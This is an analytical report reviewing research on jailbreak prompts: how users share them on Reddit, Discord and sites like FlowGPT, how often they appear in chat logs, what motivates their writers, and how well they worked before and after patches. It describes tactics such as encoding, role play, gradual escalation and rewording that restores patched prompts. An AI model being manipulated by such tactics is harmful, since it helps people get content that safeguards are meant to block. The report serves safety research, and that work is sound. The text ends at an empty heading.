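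The most prolific user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. This user also discussed strategy with others and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for use on GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, though some took much longer. The "Anarchy" family, which asks for unethical or amoral answers, began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found users asking others not to repost prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, so the delay may have been deliberate.

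Most of this activity is better described as "crowd-sourcing", the term Shen and colleagues use, than as "coordination". Coordination means that people agree on what each of them will do, but most of these accounts posted one jailbreak and never posted another. They could build on one another's work without any agreement because the prompts were public and anyone could edit them.

The Discord users who asked for secrecy are an exception, since keeping a prompt off public sites only works if everybody on the server cooperates. The long-running accounts are a less clear case, because their users were persistent and some joined shared discussions, but one person revising prompts for eight months isn't coordination. The records also can't rule out that some of the 28 were working together in private, or that one person had several accounts.

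Banning all 28 persistent accounts would have left more than four-fifths of the collection in place, and others could still have copied their prompts. Bans might have helped developers a good deal if a small organised group had written most of the jailbreaks.

### Votes, comments and revisions

According to Piet and colleagues, users submitted prompts to JailbreakChat, and the prompts appeared on the site after a brief check. Logged-in users could vote a prompt up if it worked or down if it didn't, and they could change their vote later. The site sorted prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, with the highest-scoring near the top.

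Voting on shared prompts is an easy way to test them, but vote totals respond slowly to a patch. Suppose a prompt has 500 net votes when a patch breaks it, and then loses two a day. A new prompt that works has 40 and gains ten a day. The broken prompt will rank higher for another 38 days, unless many of its supporters come back to change their votes.

Piet and colleagues reconstructed the votes from 188 archived copies of the site, made between February and December 2023, and used them to simulate which prompts people might have used each day. Nobody observed which prompts people actually used. The simulation assumed that novices choose prompts with probability proportional to their net votes, and experienced users with probability proportional to how fast those votes are rising. With only the two prompts above to choose from, on the day of the patch a novice would pick the broken one 93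 per cent of the time, because it had 500 of the 540 net votes, and an experienced user would always pick the new one. Over the ten months, different prompts were chosen most often at different times in the simulation.

The two studies disagree about how long the site was active. Shen and colleagues write that it stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues write that it ran until 2024. Perhaps few new prompts appeared after May while people kept voting on the old ones, since Shen and colleagues collected 79 prompts from the site and Piet and colleagues had 76 after some filtering.

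On Reddit and Discord, comments served the same purpose as votes. Shen and colleagues found that the discussion under a jailbreak often concerned whether it worked. A comment can be more useful than a vote because the commenter can say which question the model refused and what change of wording fixed the problem. Somebody then posts the changed version, and other people try it. But commenters don't test under controlled conditions, and a model may answer a prompt one day and refuse it the next, so some of their verdicts will be wrong.

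Revision seems to have made the prompts longer. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts, and grew longer over the year. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Users may have responded to each update by adding instructions, but three peaks in one year are weak evidence for that.

The wording of jailbreaks changed more than the technique. Piet and colleagues found that universal jailbreaks evolved gradually over 2023, as one would expect if most people writing them started from someone else's prompt.

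Most of this activity involved ChatGPT. Users of FlowGPT had to state which model a prompt was for, and about 90 per cent of the site's jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted terms in about 66,000 posts from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI in March 2023 and found that users there preferred the word "jailbreak" to "prompt injection".

### Prompts packaged with a model

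Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62 and 100 per cent of each month's jailbreaks in the collection. From September, websites supplied more than 75 per cent. Shen and colleagues attribute this to sites such as FlowGPT, where users began to publish a jailbreak prompt and a model together as a kind of service. The forums then served more to advertise these services.

A packaged prompt already contains the exploit, so the user only has to type the payload. The author can also revise the prompt without users having to copy it again.

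Two of the largest families, "Exception" and "Narrative", appeared only on FlowGPT. The 1,036 single-purpose role-play prompts that Piet and colleagues removed from their version of the data also all came from FlowGPT. So some of the shift was probably a change in what people were making, from general-purpose exploits to characters for explicit role play.

Some of the rise in the websites' share may also come from how Shen and colleagues collected the data. They chose their six Discord servers at the start, and prompts from three of them stop by September 2023. Their Reddit collection ends on 30 November, so December has no Reddit posts. Users who moved to a new server would have disappeared from the count, and the websites' share would have risen even if nobody had moved to a website. In a later collection, *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9 per cent of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, so it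 was still a source of new prompts.

### Shared prompts in real conversations

Researchers need records of conversations to find out whether people use these prompts. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.04 million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded and published. The conversations came from 204,736 internet addresses, a count the researchers use to estimate the number of users.

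They report that many of the jailbreaks in these conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online. For the seven most prominent, they counted how often each occurred, how many users tried it, and how often one of two automatic classifiers flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic. The uses per user in the table are the number of occurrences divided by the number of users.

| Shared prompt | Occurrences | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged |
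|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

The "Do Anything Now" prompt had by far the most users, but on average they used it only four or five times. Narotica had fewer than half as many users, who returned to it far more often. People seem to try a prompt because it is well known and keep using it if it gives them what they want.

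The last column does not reliably show which exploit was strongest. Zhao and colleagues counted a success when a classifier flagged the reply, and such classifiers readily flag sexual content, so a prompt for writing erotica will score well whenever it works. If "Do Anything Now" got the model to give calmly worded instructions for fraud, the classifiers might well not have flagged them. That prompt's score of 16 per cent may reflect OpenAI's patches, the measure, or both.

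Alphabreak's name is one of the characteristic words of the "Anarchy" family, which links it to the Discord records. If it is the same prompt, at least 72 people used it on a public research chatbot, despite requests on Discord not to spread such prompts.

The seven prompts, the best-known shared jailbreaks, were a small part of what people did with the free and anonymous chatbot. They occurred 9,845 times in total, which is just under 1 per cent of the data if each occurrence was a separate conversation, or about 0.4 per cent if Zhao and colleagues counted single messages. At most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6 per cent, used any of them. These are minimum figures for forum jailbreaks as a whole, because they leave out every less popular prompt.

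Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a similar set of a million conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged about 5 per cent of them. Zheng and colleagues counted a jailbreak attempt whenever the classifier flagged something the user wrote, and a success whenever it flagged something the model wrote.

| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes |
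|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 |

The gap between Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, and Llama 2 is so large that flaws in the measure are unlikely to explain it. The number of attempts is harder to interpret. The rule counts an insult as a jailbreak attempt but may miss a role-play prompt with a politely worded payload. Nearly a quarter of the conversations with Vicuna-33B count as attempts, compared with about 3 per cent for Vicuna-13B. A few heavy users or an automated script could have produced that difference, and Zheng and colleagues warn that they didn't remove duplicates. These numbers therefore can't be used to estimate how many people brought a prompt from a forum.

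### Tactics that users invent themselves

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) searched both sets of logs for jailbreak tactics. Jiang and colleagues took the prompts from single-exchange conversations that the moderation classifier had flagged and gave them to a model with only light safety training. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer, about 16,850 in all, reasoning that the model would refuse a plainly worded harmful request but answer a disguised one.

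The researchers read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for those tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 instances, an average of about six per prompt, and the researchers grouped them by meaning into 5,688 clusters. Earlier work hadn't systematically documented some of the tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful material, blaming the model in advance for not complying, and presenting the request as a joke.

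The same procedure found only 510 clusters in 666 jailbreak prompts from an earlier collection of forum posts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary users' prompts are the richer source. Those prompts are more varied in total, but there were 25 times as many of them, and a larger sample will nearly always contain more clusters. The forum jailbreaks had slightly more tactics per prompt (6.57 against 6.26). A fair comparison would have counted the clusters in 666 prompts drawn at random from the logs.

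It is also unclear how many of the tactics users invented themselves. Many people in WildChat pasted prompts from the internet, so some of the 16,850 are likely to be forum jailbreaks or edited copies of them. GPT-4, which did the labelling, may also have split one tactic into several with slightly different definitions. The study is still good evidence that people disguise requests in many ways that the well-known forum prompts don't include, so a developer who patched every prompt on Reddit would still face improvised ones.

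### Whether jailbreaks are getting more complex

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compares jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a text can be compressed. It uses 2.2 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and four smaller sets, two of which came from public hacking events at the DEF CON security conference.

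They report differences as Cliff's delta, which can be written as

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

where X is the score of a randomly chosen jailbreak message and Y that of a randomly chosen ordinary one. A delta of 0 means that neither tends to score higher. The largest difference between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations was in length, with a delta of 0.20. If we ignore ties, this means that the jailbreak message was the longer of the two in 60 per cent of pairs. Nearly all the other differences were negligible. In WildChat, the complexity of users' messages also stayed about the same over time, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic.

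Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex human jailbreaks get, and that this contradicts the common picture of an escalating arms race. The conclusion depends heavily on their definition of a successful jailbreak, which is any conversation where both the user's text and the model's are toxic, whatever the user intended. This includes a crude request that gets a crude answer, but excludes using "Do Anything Now" to get a politely worded phishing email. If the jailbreak group consists largely of crude but ordinary requests, it will look like ordinary conversation. Shen and colleagues, who started from prompts that users themselves called jailbreaks, found that they were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and getting longer over time.

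The complexity of a prompt is also a poor measure of the work behind it. A user can paste someone else's complex prompt with almost no effort, and a short prompt may have taken its author a hundred attempts.

The drop in toxic replies is better supported, though its cause is less clear. Zhao and colleagues saw the same fall in mid-2023 and attributed it mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. But they also suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October to save money, so the mix of models changed at nearly the same time.

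### How many people try

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 42 per cent of those who answered had seen a chatbot refuse a task. About 28 per cent, or roughly two-thirds of those who had seen a refusal, had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, and half of them had tried more than once. The reasons for trying were split about equally among entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information.

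The 28 per cent is far above the 0.6 per cent of WildChat addresses that used one of the seven famous prompts, but the two figures measure different things. Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to get past a refusal, including rephrasing a question. One respondent wanted help with a gory scene for a book, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood. Grosse and Ebert also asked about everything people had ever done with a chatbot, while an address in WildChat may represent a single visit. Still, the gap is so wide that most people who push back against a refusal probably do it in their own words, without a prompt from a forum.

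### Private channels, deleted posts and silent readers

All these records miss the people who hide most carefully. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory, so their study could not have included groups that stayed out of it. The requests for secrecy on the servers they did find suggest that other, more private groups may exist, but don't show how many.

*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a study of how Discord's users report abuse, notes that people can edit or delete their messages, leaving no accessible history except a label on edited ones. If someone refines a jailbreak by editing the same post, only the latest version remains for a researcher to collect. The 28 persistent accounts may therefore have revised their prompts more often than the collection shows, and so may some people whom it counts as posting once.

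The number of readers is the largest unknown. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and they collected prompts from 183 of its accounts, or about one member in 74. The other members may have copied prompts every day or never. People can also read a public forum without joining it, and the forum's posts don't show when someone copies a prompt.

WildChat gives a partial answer, but its users chose a free service that required no account. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) argues that this anonymity attracts more jailbreak attempts than a commercial service like ChatGPT would receive. WildChat could also contain fewer attempts, since its users had all agreed to have their conversations published and some would have taken their worst requests elsewhere. Chatbot developers could find out by searching their own logs for copies of known prompts, but as Zheng and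 colleagues observe, companies often keep such data to themselves for competitive reasons.

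## What the people who write jailbreaks say

Forum posts and chat logs preserve people's prompts but seldom their reasons for writing them. To learn those reasons, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately attacked language models. The interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* took place in December 2022 and January 2023, while Reddit users were still revising the first "Do Anything Now" prompts.

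### Finding and interviewing the attackers

Inie and colleagues used snowball sampling, first approaching the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and then asking each interviewee to suggest others. This method suits a small scene with no membership list, but the people recruited tend to know one another already. The 28 interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some attacked models for a living. The acknowledgements list Goodside, Greshake and Willison among the participants, so the sample included some of the best-known people in the field.

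The interviews lasted just under an hour on average. After the first one, the researchers prioritized asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples improved the conversation.

They analysed the recordings with grounded theory, a method used when too little is known about a subject to form a hypothesis. Analysis starts with the first interview and shapes the later ones. Researchers attach short labels to passages (here 265 labels on more than 2,000 passages), group the labels into categories, and work out how the categories relate to one central activity. They stop interviewing when new interviews hardly change the categories.

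This method works well for identifying which motives and techniques exist, but it can't measure how common they are, and Inie and colleagues mostly avoided giving counts. One interviewee also joined the analysis and became a co-author, which brought in useful knowledge but left the analysts somewhat less detached from their subject.

The interviewees did not agree on a name for what they did. Six called it "prompt engineering" and only two "jailbreaking", while others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming", which means testing a system by attacking it, and their definition excludes malicious intent. Their conclusion that the activity is non-malicious is therefore partly true by definition.

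### Motives

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would wonder whether a model could do a particular thing, then spend an hour or two trying to make it happen. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead.

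Others worried about the technology. One wanted the public to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive could keep more powerful models under control. Another publicised prompt injection so that developers would know which applications not to build. Reputation and work also motivated some participants. One had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw, and another hoped for a job offer.

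Objections to restrictions are harder to find in these interviews. Several participants doubted that offensive language was among the more serious harms, and one complained that the model's answers were so bland that it seemed to have an incurable case of "LinkedIn brain". But Inie and colleagues don't list opposition to the rules as a separate motive. Willison had met people who dismissed safety filters as censorship, so some people do hold this view, but it may not be what motivates people to write jailbreaks.

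The UK survey by Grosse and Ebert offers a partial check. The 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal cited entertainment, testing limits and seeking information about equally often. About 100 of them gave more than one of these reasons, so sorting people into the curious and the playful is somewhat artificial. However, the questionnaire listed only these three motives. Respondents could add their own, and two did, but people are much less likely to volunteer an embarrassing reason than to tick a box for it.

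Sexual content is probably the motive that interviews miss most. It barely appears in the accounts that Inie and colleagues collected, yet the shared prompts that people in the WildChat logs returned to most often were for erotica. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, used 609 conversations with Luda, a South Korean social chatbot with the persona of a female student. Users had posted screenshots of them on a fan forum. Three annotators had judged the purpose of each conversation:

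| Purpose, as judged by annotators | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Casual conversation, no test | 300 |
| Technical test | 109 |
| Seeing how Luda reacted to social issues | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

"Taming" here means sexually objectifying the chatbot and training it to respond as the user likes. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60) and could only guess at users' motives. Users also chose which conversations to post. Choi and colleagues use "jailbreak" more loosely than this report does, to mean almost any attempt to push the character past its limits. Still, people posting for other fans of a chatbot showed behavior that few would describe to a researcher on a recorded video call.

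None of the 28 interviewees admitted to criminal aims, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to disclose illegal activity. The sample was also too small to rule out such aims among jailbreak writers. If one writer in 50 had them, a random sample of 28 would include no such writer 57 per cent of the time (0.98²⁸). The interviewees were volunteers recommended by other volunteers, and a sample like that is even less likely to include someone with criminal aims.

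Gender shows how unrepresentative such a sample can be. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about 32 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the women had tried to get past a refusal, which made women about a quarter of those who had tried. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people, at least 24 of them men. They had approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four agreed to talk. We can't make the same comparison for criminals, because nobody has a survey of them.

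### What they do

Inie and colleagues sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies, comprising 35 techniques.

| Category | Strategies | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | Writes in code or a cipher, overrides earlier instructions, or changes the tone |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion; Socratic questioning | Argues as if with a person, or asks innocent-sounding questions that bring out bias |
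| Possible worlds | Emulation; world building | Describes an imaginary computer or world where the rule doesn't apply |
| Fictionalising | Switching genre; re-storying; role play | Asks for a poem or forum post, redirects a story, or assigns a character |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Regenerates the answer repeatedly, or asks the model how to improve the prompt |

The interviewees were using encoding and role play months before Wei and colleagues explained why they work. That explanation attributes the success of encoding to mismatched generalisation and that of role play to competing objectives. Many interviewees worked by intuition, and one compared the available techniques to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents.

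The hobbyists mostly spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They didn't expect an attack to keep working for long, since a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. Some saw methods stop working during the weeks of the study. Specific techniques went out of date faster than the strategies behind them. One participant predicted that attacks relying on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would outlast simple orders to ignore instructions. Role play has lasted a long time, which fits that prediction fairly well.

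### Learning from one another

One interviewee estimated that the active group on Twitter (now X) had at most a dozen people. They met in group chats, where somebody would post something strange and the others would adopt it or vary it, as in improvised comedy. Other participants said they found prompts on Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Participants were careful to give credit, and one who had written a widely read collection of jailbreaks insisted that most of the examples were other people's.

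Professional red teamers learned from the same sources. A member of one company's red team said the team had begun with an academic framework for attacking machine learning systems, but started over when it turned to language models and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months. Red teamers from different employers also talked in an invitation-only Slack group.

Most participants had no system for tracking their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should have one. Their knowledge was scattered across screenshots, private notes and blog posts, so a newcomer could find plenty of successes but had little way to learn which attempts had failed.

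The platform people use may affect how fast they improve a prompt. *PrompTrend* attributes the large share of jailbreaks that first appear on Discord to the platform's real-time channels and light moderation, which it says speed up revision. This is a plausible interpretation, but the researchers did not ask users about it.

### Whether beginners can write a jailbreak

The interviewees were mostly enthusiasts, so their success doesn't show what an ordinary user can do. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and gave each a $15 gift card. All had used ChatGPT, and most were between 18 and 25. The researchers classed the half who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10 as novices, and the other half as experts.

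Every participant got the same payload, a request for help with a believable fake news story, and had to get GPT-3.5 to answer it in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as many times as they liked and stop at any time. The researchers then scored the answers by hand.

Fifty people, 39 of them novices, asked the question directly, and the model refused every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. Giving the request a different setting or purpose did work. Most experts imitated known prompts and often reused their wording, including the name DAN. The novices knew fewer prompts to copy and wrote more varied ones. Some disguised the request as a way of protecting somebody, which the researchers hadn't seen before. Everyone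 who used this disguise got at least one detailed answer.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people often succeeded at jailbreaking whatever their expertise. Experts still tended to succeed more often and get more detailed answers, while some novices never got an answer.

Half of each group could also use ChatGPT as an assistant. It usually refused to write a whole jailbreak, but it would supply parts, such as a list of plausible excuses. The best scores of participants with ChatGPT did not differ significantly from those of participants without it (p = 0.12), though with 46 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

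The experiment also recorded failed prompts, which forums rarely include. The participants produced at least 766 of them, about eight each. Yu and colleagues used a program to reword these with a language model for up to 100 rounds, and 729 eventually worked. Many of the beginners who gave up might therefore have succeeded with more patience or automated help.

One participant suggested moving from a harmless request to the forbidden one in small steps. When the researchers briefly tried this, the model refused halfway through. But one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had used the same approach to get a model to explain how to turn the world into paper clips. A technique that fails in a short trial may still work on another model or for a more patient user.

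GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a fake news story is an easy payload because anyone can tell whether it is believable, so a novice knows when the jailbreak has worked. A novice who got past a model's refusal to give instructions for making a dangerous chemical could still be unable to tell whether the instructions were correct.

### From public prompts to research data

Some people who now build tests for models started by reading such posts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. One became interested after seeing Reddit users share ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another watched anonymous forum users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and worked with colleagues to collect the discussions as data.

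Choi and colleagues turned forum posts of conversations with Luda into a test of whether a model recognises what a user is doing, which is different from whether it refuses. They started with 639 screenshots that earlier researchers had collected and labelled, and removed 30 on which the annotators disagreed. Software turned the images into text, and a hired worker corrected the errors and marked who was speaking. The researchers then made each conversation into a multiple-choice question about the user's purpose. GPT-4 chose the same purpose as the annotators only 38 per cent of the time, and often chose testing where they had chosen casual chat.

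Other researchers filter what they collect. One interviewee kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged and that drew answers another classifier rated as harmful. The moderation classifier could miss politely worded exploits, as in the chat-log studies.

Only four of the 22 interviewees built their data from people's interactions with models, and some of those interactions came from organised sessions rather than forums. Ten reused existing collections, often because earlier papers had used them and a fair comparison required the same data. They usually adopted the collection's definition of harm as well. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees rarely challenged these definitions, but one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with their labels. Another found that many of the harmful requests in BeaverTails,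 a similar set, were rewordings of one another.

Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied only single-message attacks. Such attacks include prompts copied whole from Reddit, but not the gradual persuasion that some of Inie and colleagues' interviewees relied on. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews provide little information about how developers turn public jailbreaks into internal tests.

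## Experiments with forum prompts and open contests

Forum users usually have only a few comments from which to judge whether a jailbreak works. Shen and colleagues tested a sample of the prompts they had collected on six models, asking each model the same questions with and without a jailbreak. Other researchers have run open contests in which crowds attack models for prizes or points. Contests record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so researchers can use them to calculate success rates, which they can't do from forum posts.

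### Replaying forum prompts on six models

For the exploits, Shen and colleagues took the 11 prompt families with at least nine members. From each they picked five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the one closest to the rest in wording, and two at random. For the payloads, GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. (The researchers left out child sexual abuse.) Because a model's answers vary, they ran every combination five times:

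390 questions × 55 prompts × 5 repeats = 107,250

That is the number of samples for each model. All six together make about 640,000.

An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question. If somebody asked how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the model only explained what botnets are, the attempt failed. The researchers used ChatGLM, one of the six models tested, to label the answers. Given 15 labelled examples, it matched the researchers' own labels on about 90 per cent of 400 answers. Roughly one label in ten may therefore be wrong, so small differences in the results don't mean much.

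| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Five prompts did so on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for over 240 days. Most of the writers were targeting ChatGPT, but the best prompt for each of the other models still worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Prompt length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and the correlation could easily have been chance.

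### The same questions without a jailbreak

GPT-3.5 answered 41 per cent of the forbidden questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy restricted many things that the model rarely refused, such as advice on how to write a will that keeps inheritance tax down.

The average of 0.685 therefore combines two different results. On six subjects, including fraud, malware and hate speech, GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15 per cent of the plain questions. Jailbreaks raised the average across those six from 9 to 60 per cent, but across the other seven only from 69 to 76 per cent. The overall average understates how much difference the prompts made on subjects where the model usually refused the plain questions.

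Some jailbreak prompts made refusal more likely. GPT-3.5 answered 97 per cent of plain questions about political lobbying but only 90 per cent with a jailbreak. PaLM 2's answer rate fell from 99 to 72 per cent on lobbying and from 69 to 45 per cent on pornography. After reading the answers, Shen and colleagues attributed the drops mainly to badly designed prompts. One prompt from the "Exception" family, for example, casts the model as a character for sexual role play. Asked under this prompt for a series of campaign emails, GPT-3.5 declined because emails weren't the character's purpose, though it would readily have written them on a plain request.

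A single-purpose prompt like that was not designed for other payloads, so including it lowers the average for forum jailbreaks, even though it may have satisfied its author.

### ChatGPT in November 2023

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They also tried 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller families.

| Version | No jailbreak | 55 prompts, average | 55 prompts, best | 129 other prompts, average | 129 other prompts, best |
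|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

Little changed in June. In November, 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9 per cent) fell below 0.1, including those that had worked best before. The model still answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak as often as before, so asking directly was four times as likely to get an answer as adding a forum jailbreak.

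The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside one of the failed exploits. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the exploits themselves, whatever request they contained. Such a safeguard also blocks harmless requests, though few people have reason to put one inside a jailbreak.

Three prompts from the smaller families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80 per cent of the time. Perhaps they kept working because few people knew about them, which would fit the requests on Discord to keep prompts off public sites, but three prompts are too few to establish that.

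### Rewording the patched prompts

A patch that detects an exploit by its wording should fail when the wording changes. To test this, Shen and colleagues translated the prompts from English into Chinese and back, had GPT-3.5 rephrase them under two instructions, and added typos to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the words.

| Change to the prompt | Average | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
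| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| Rephrasing by GPT-3.5, first instruction | 0.376 | 0.687 |
| Rephrasing by GPT-3.5, second instruction | 0.359 | 0.714 |
| Errors in 1% of words | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| Errors in 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Errors in 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |

The rise from 0.477 to 0.857 applies only to the best prompt. The average was highest with errors in 5 per cent of the words and then fell, probably because more errors also garble instructions the model has to follow. Even its peak was slightly below the 0.416 for plain questions. Rewording therefore restored some prompts almost completely but left many others useless.

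Some old prompts worked again after a little rewording. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a prompt's original score, and the best prompts took between two and four. Forum users already reword one another's prompts and need only a few that work, so a patch like this one may not last long against them. A person who copies an old prompt and gives up after the first refusal is much easier to stop.

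### Three filters from 2023

Shen and colleagues also added three separate filters to the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation classifier checks the model's reply for categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. OpenChatKit's moderation model, from the company Together, rates both the question and the reply. Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails uses a second language model to check whether the incoming prompt breaks the rules.

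The three filters did little against the average prompt, which had a success rate of 0.685. OpenAI's filter cut that rate by 0.091, OpenChatKit's by 0.030 and Nvidia's by 0.019. Against the single most effective prompt, OpenAI's filter cut the success rate by 0.431, while the other two cut it by only about 0.03.

OpenAI's filter did best on health and law, where it stopped most of the answers obtained with the best prompt. This is odd, because a classifier for violence and hate has no obvious reason to flag either subject. It may have reacted to the tone of the answers rather than their subject, since some exploits order the model to swear or be offensive. If so, a politely worded exploit would get past it more easily. The filters tested were early and general-purpose, so their results don't tell us much about classifiers that developers have since trained on jailbreaks.

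### Prompts collected in 2025

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each in 71 ways, including ciphers, translations, emotional appeals, claims of expertise and role play, and sent the rewritten prompts to four OpenAI and five Claude models. The overall success rate was 2.0 per cent, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.6 per cent for GPT-4.5 to 4.1 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

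That is far below 68.5 per cent. Newer models are the obvious explanation, and the November retest supports it. The retest used the same prompts, questions and judge, and changing only the model brought the average down to 10 per cent. But OpenAI had had months to study those prompts, whereas the 2025 prompts were recent when Gasmi and colleagues collected them. The comparison suggests that developers can make this much difference, but it does not prove that they did so for new prompts.

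The choice of prompts probably matters less than one might expect. Shen and colleagues took their 55 prompts from the most widely copied families, which could have raised the success rate, but the 129 less popular prompts did nearly as well. Rewriting may have lowered the scores of the 2025 prompts, since a prompt that worked every time under one rewrite and never under the other 70 would score only 1.4 per cent. But the most successful rewrite, an emotional appeal, worked only 4.9 per cent of the time across all prompts and models, so averaging over bad rewrites can't account for most of the gap.

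The difference in scoring is a bigger problem. *PrompTrend* sorts replies into four groups: 2.0 per cent were successes, 52.9 per cent were refusals, 44.9 per cent were "neutral" (ambiguous or partly compliant), and the rest were technical errors. Shen and colleagues' judge could label replies only "yes" or "no". If it would have labelled half of the neutral replies "yes", the rate for 2025 would be about 24 per cent.

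The two tests also used payloads differently. Shen and colleagues gave every exploit the same 390 questions, many of them easy. Gasmi and colleagues' procedure sends each rewritten post as it stands, without adding standard questions. If an exploit has a blank for the question that is left empty, the model has no forbidden question to answer, so a reply that agreed to play the character would probably count as neutral.

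The same study also reports success rates of 11.3 per cent for prompts it rated low-risk and 16.9 per cent for those it rated moderate-risk, based on about 22,000 of the tests. It does not explain how these rates fit with the 2.0 per cent figure, although every prompt in the collection fell into one of those two groups. The safest reading is that pasting a forum prompt into a leading chatbot had become much less reliable by 2025. The size of the decline is hard to estimate because nobody has run the old and new prompts on the same models with the same questions and judge.

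### What a successful jailbreak is worth

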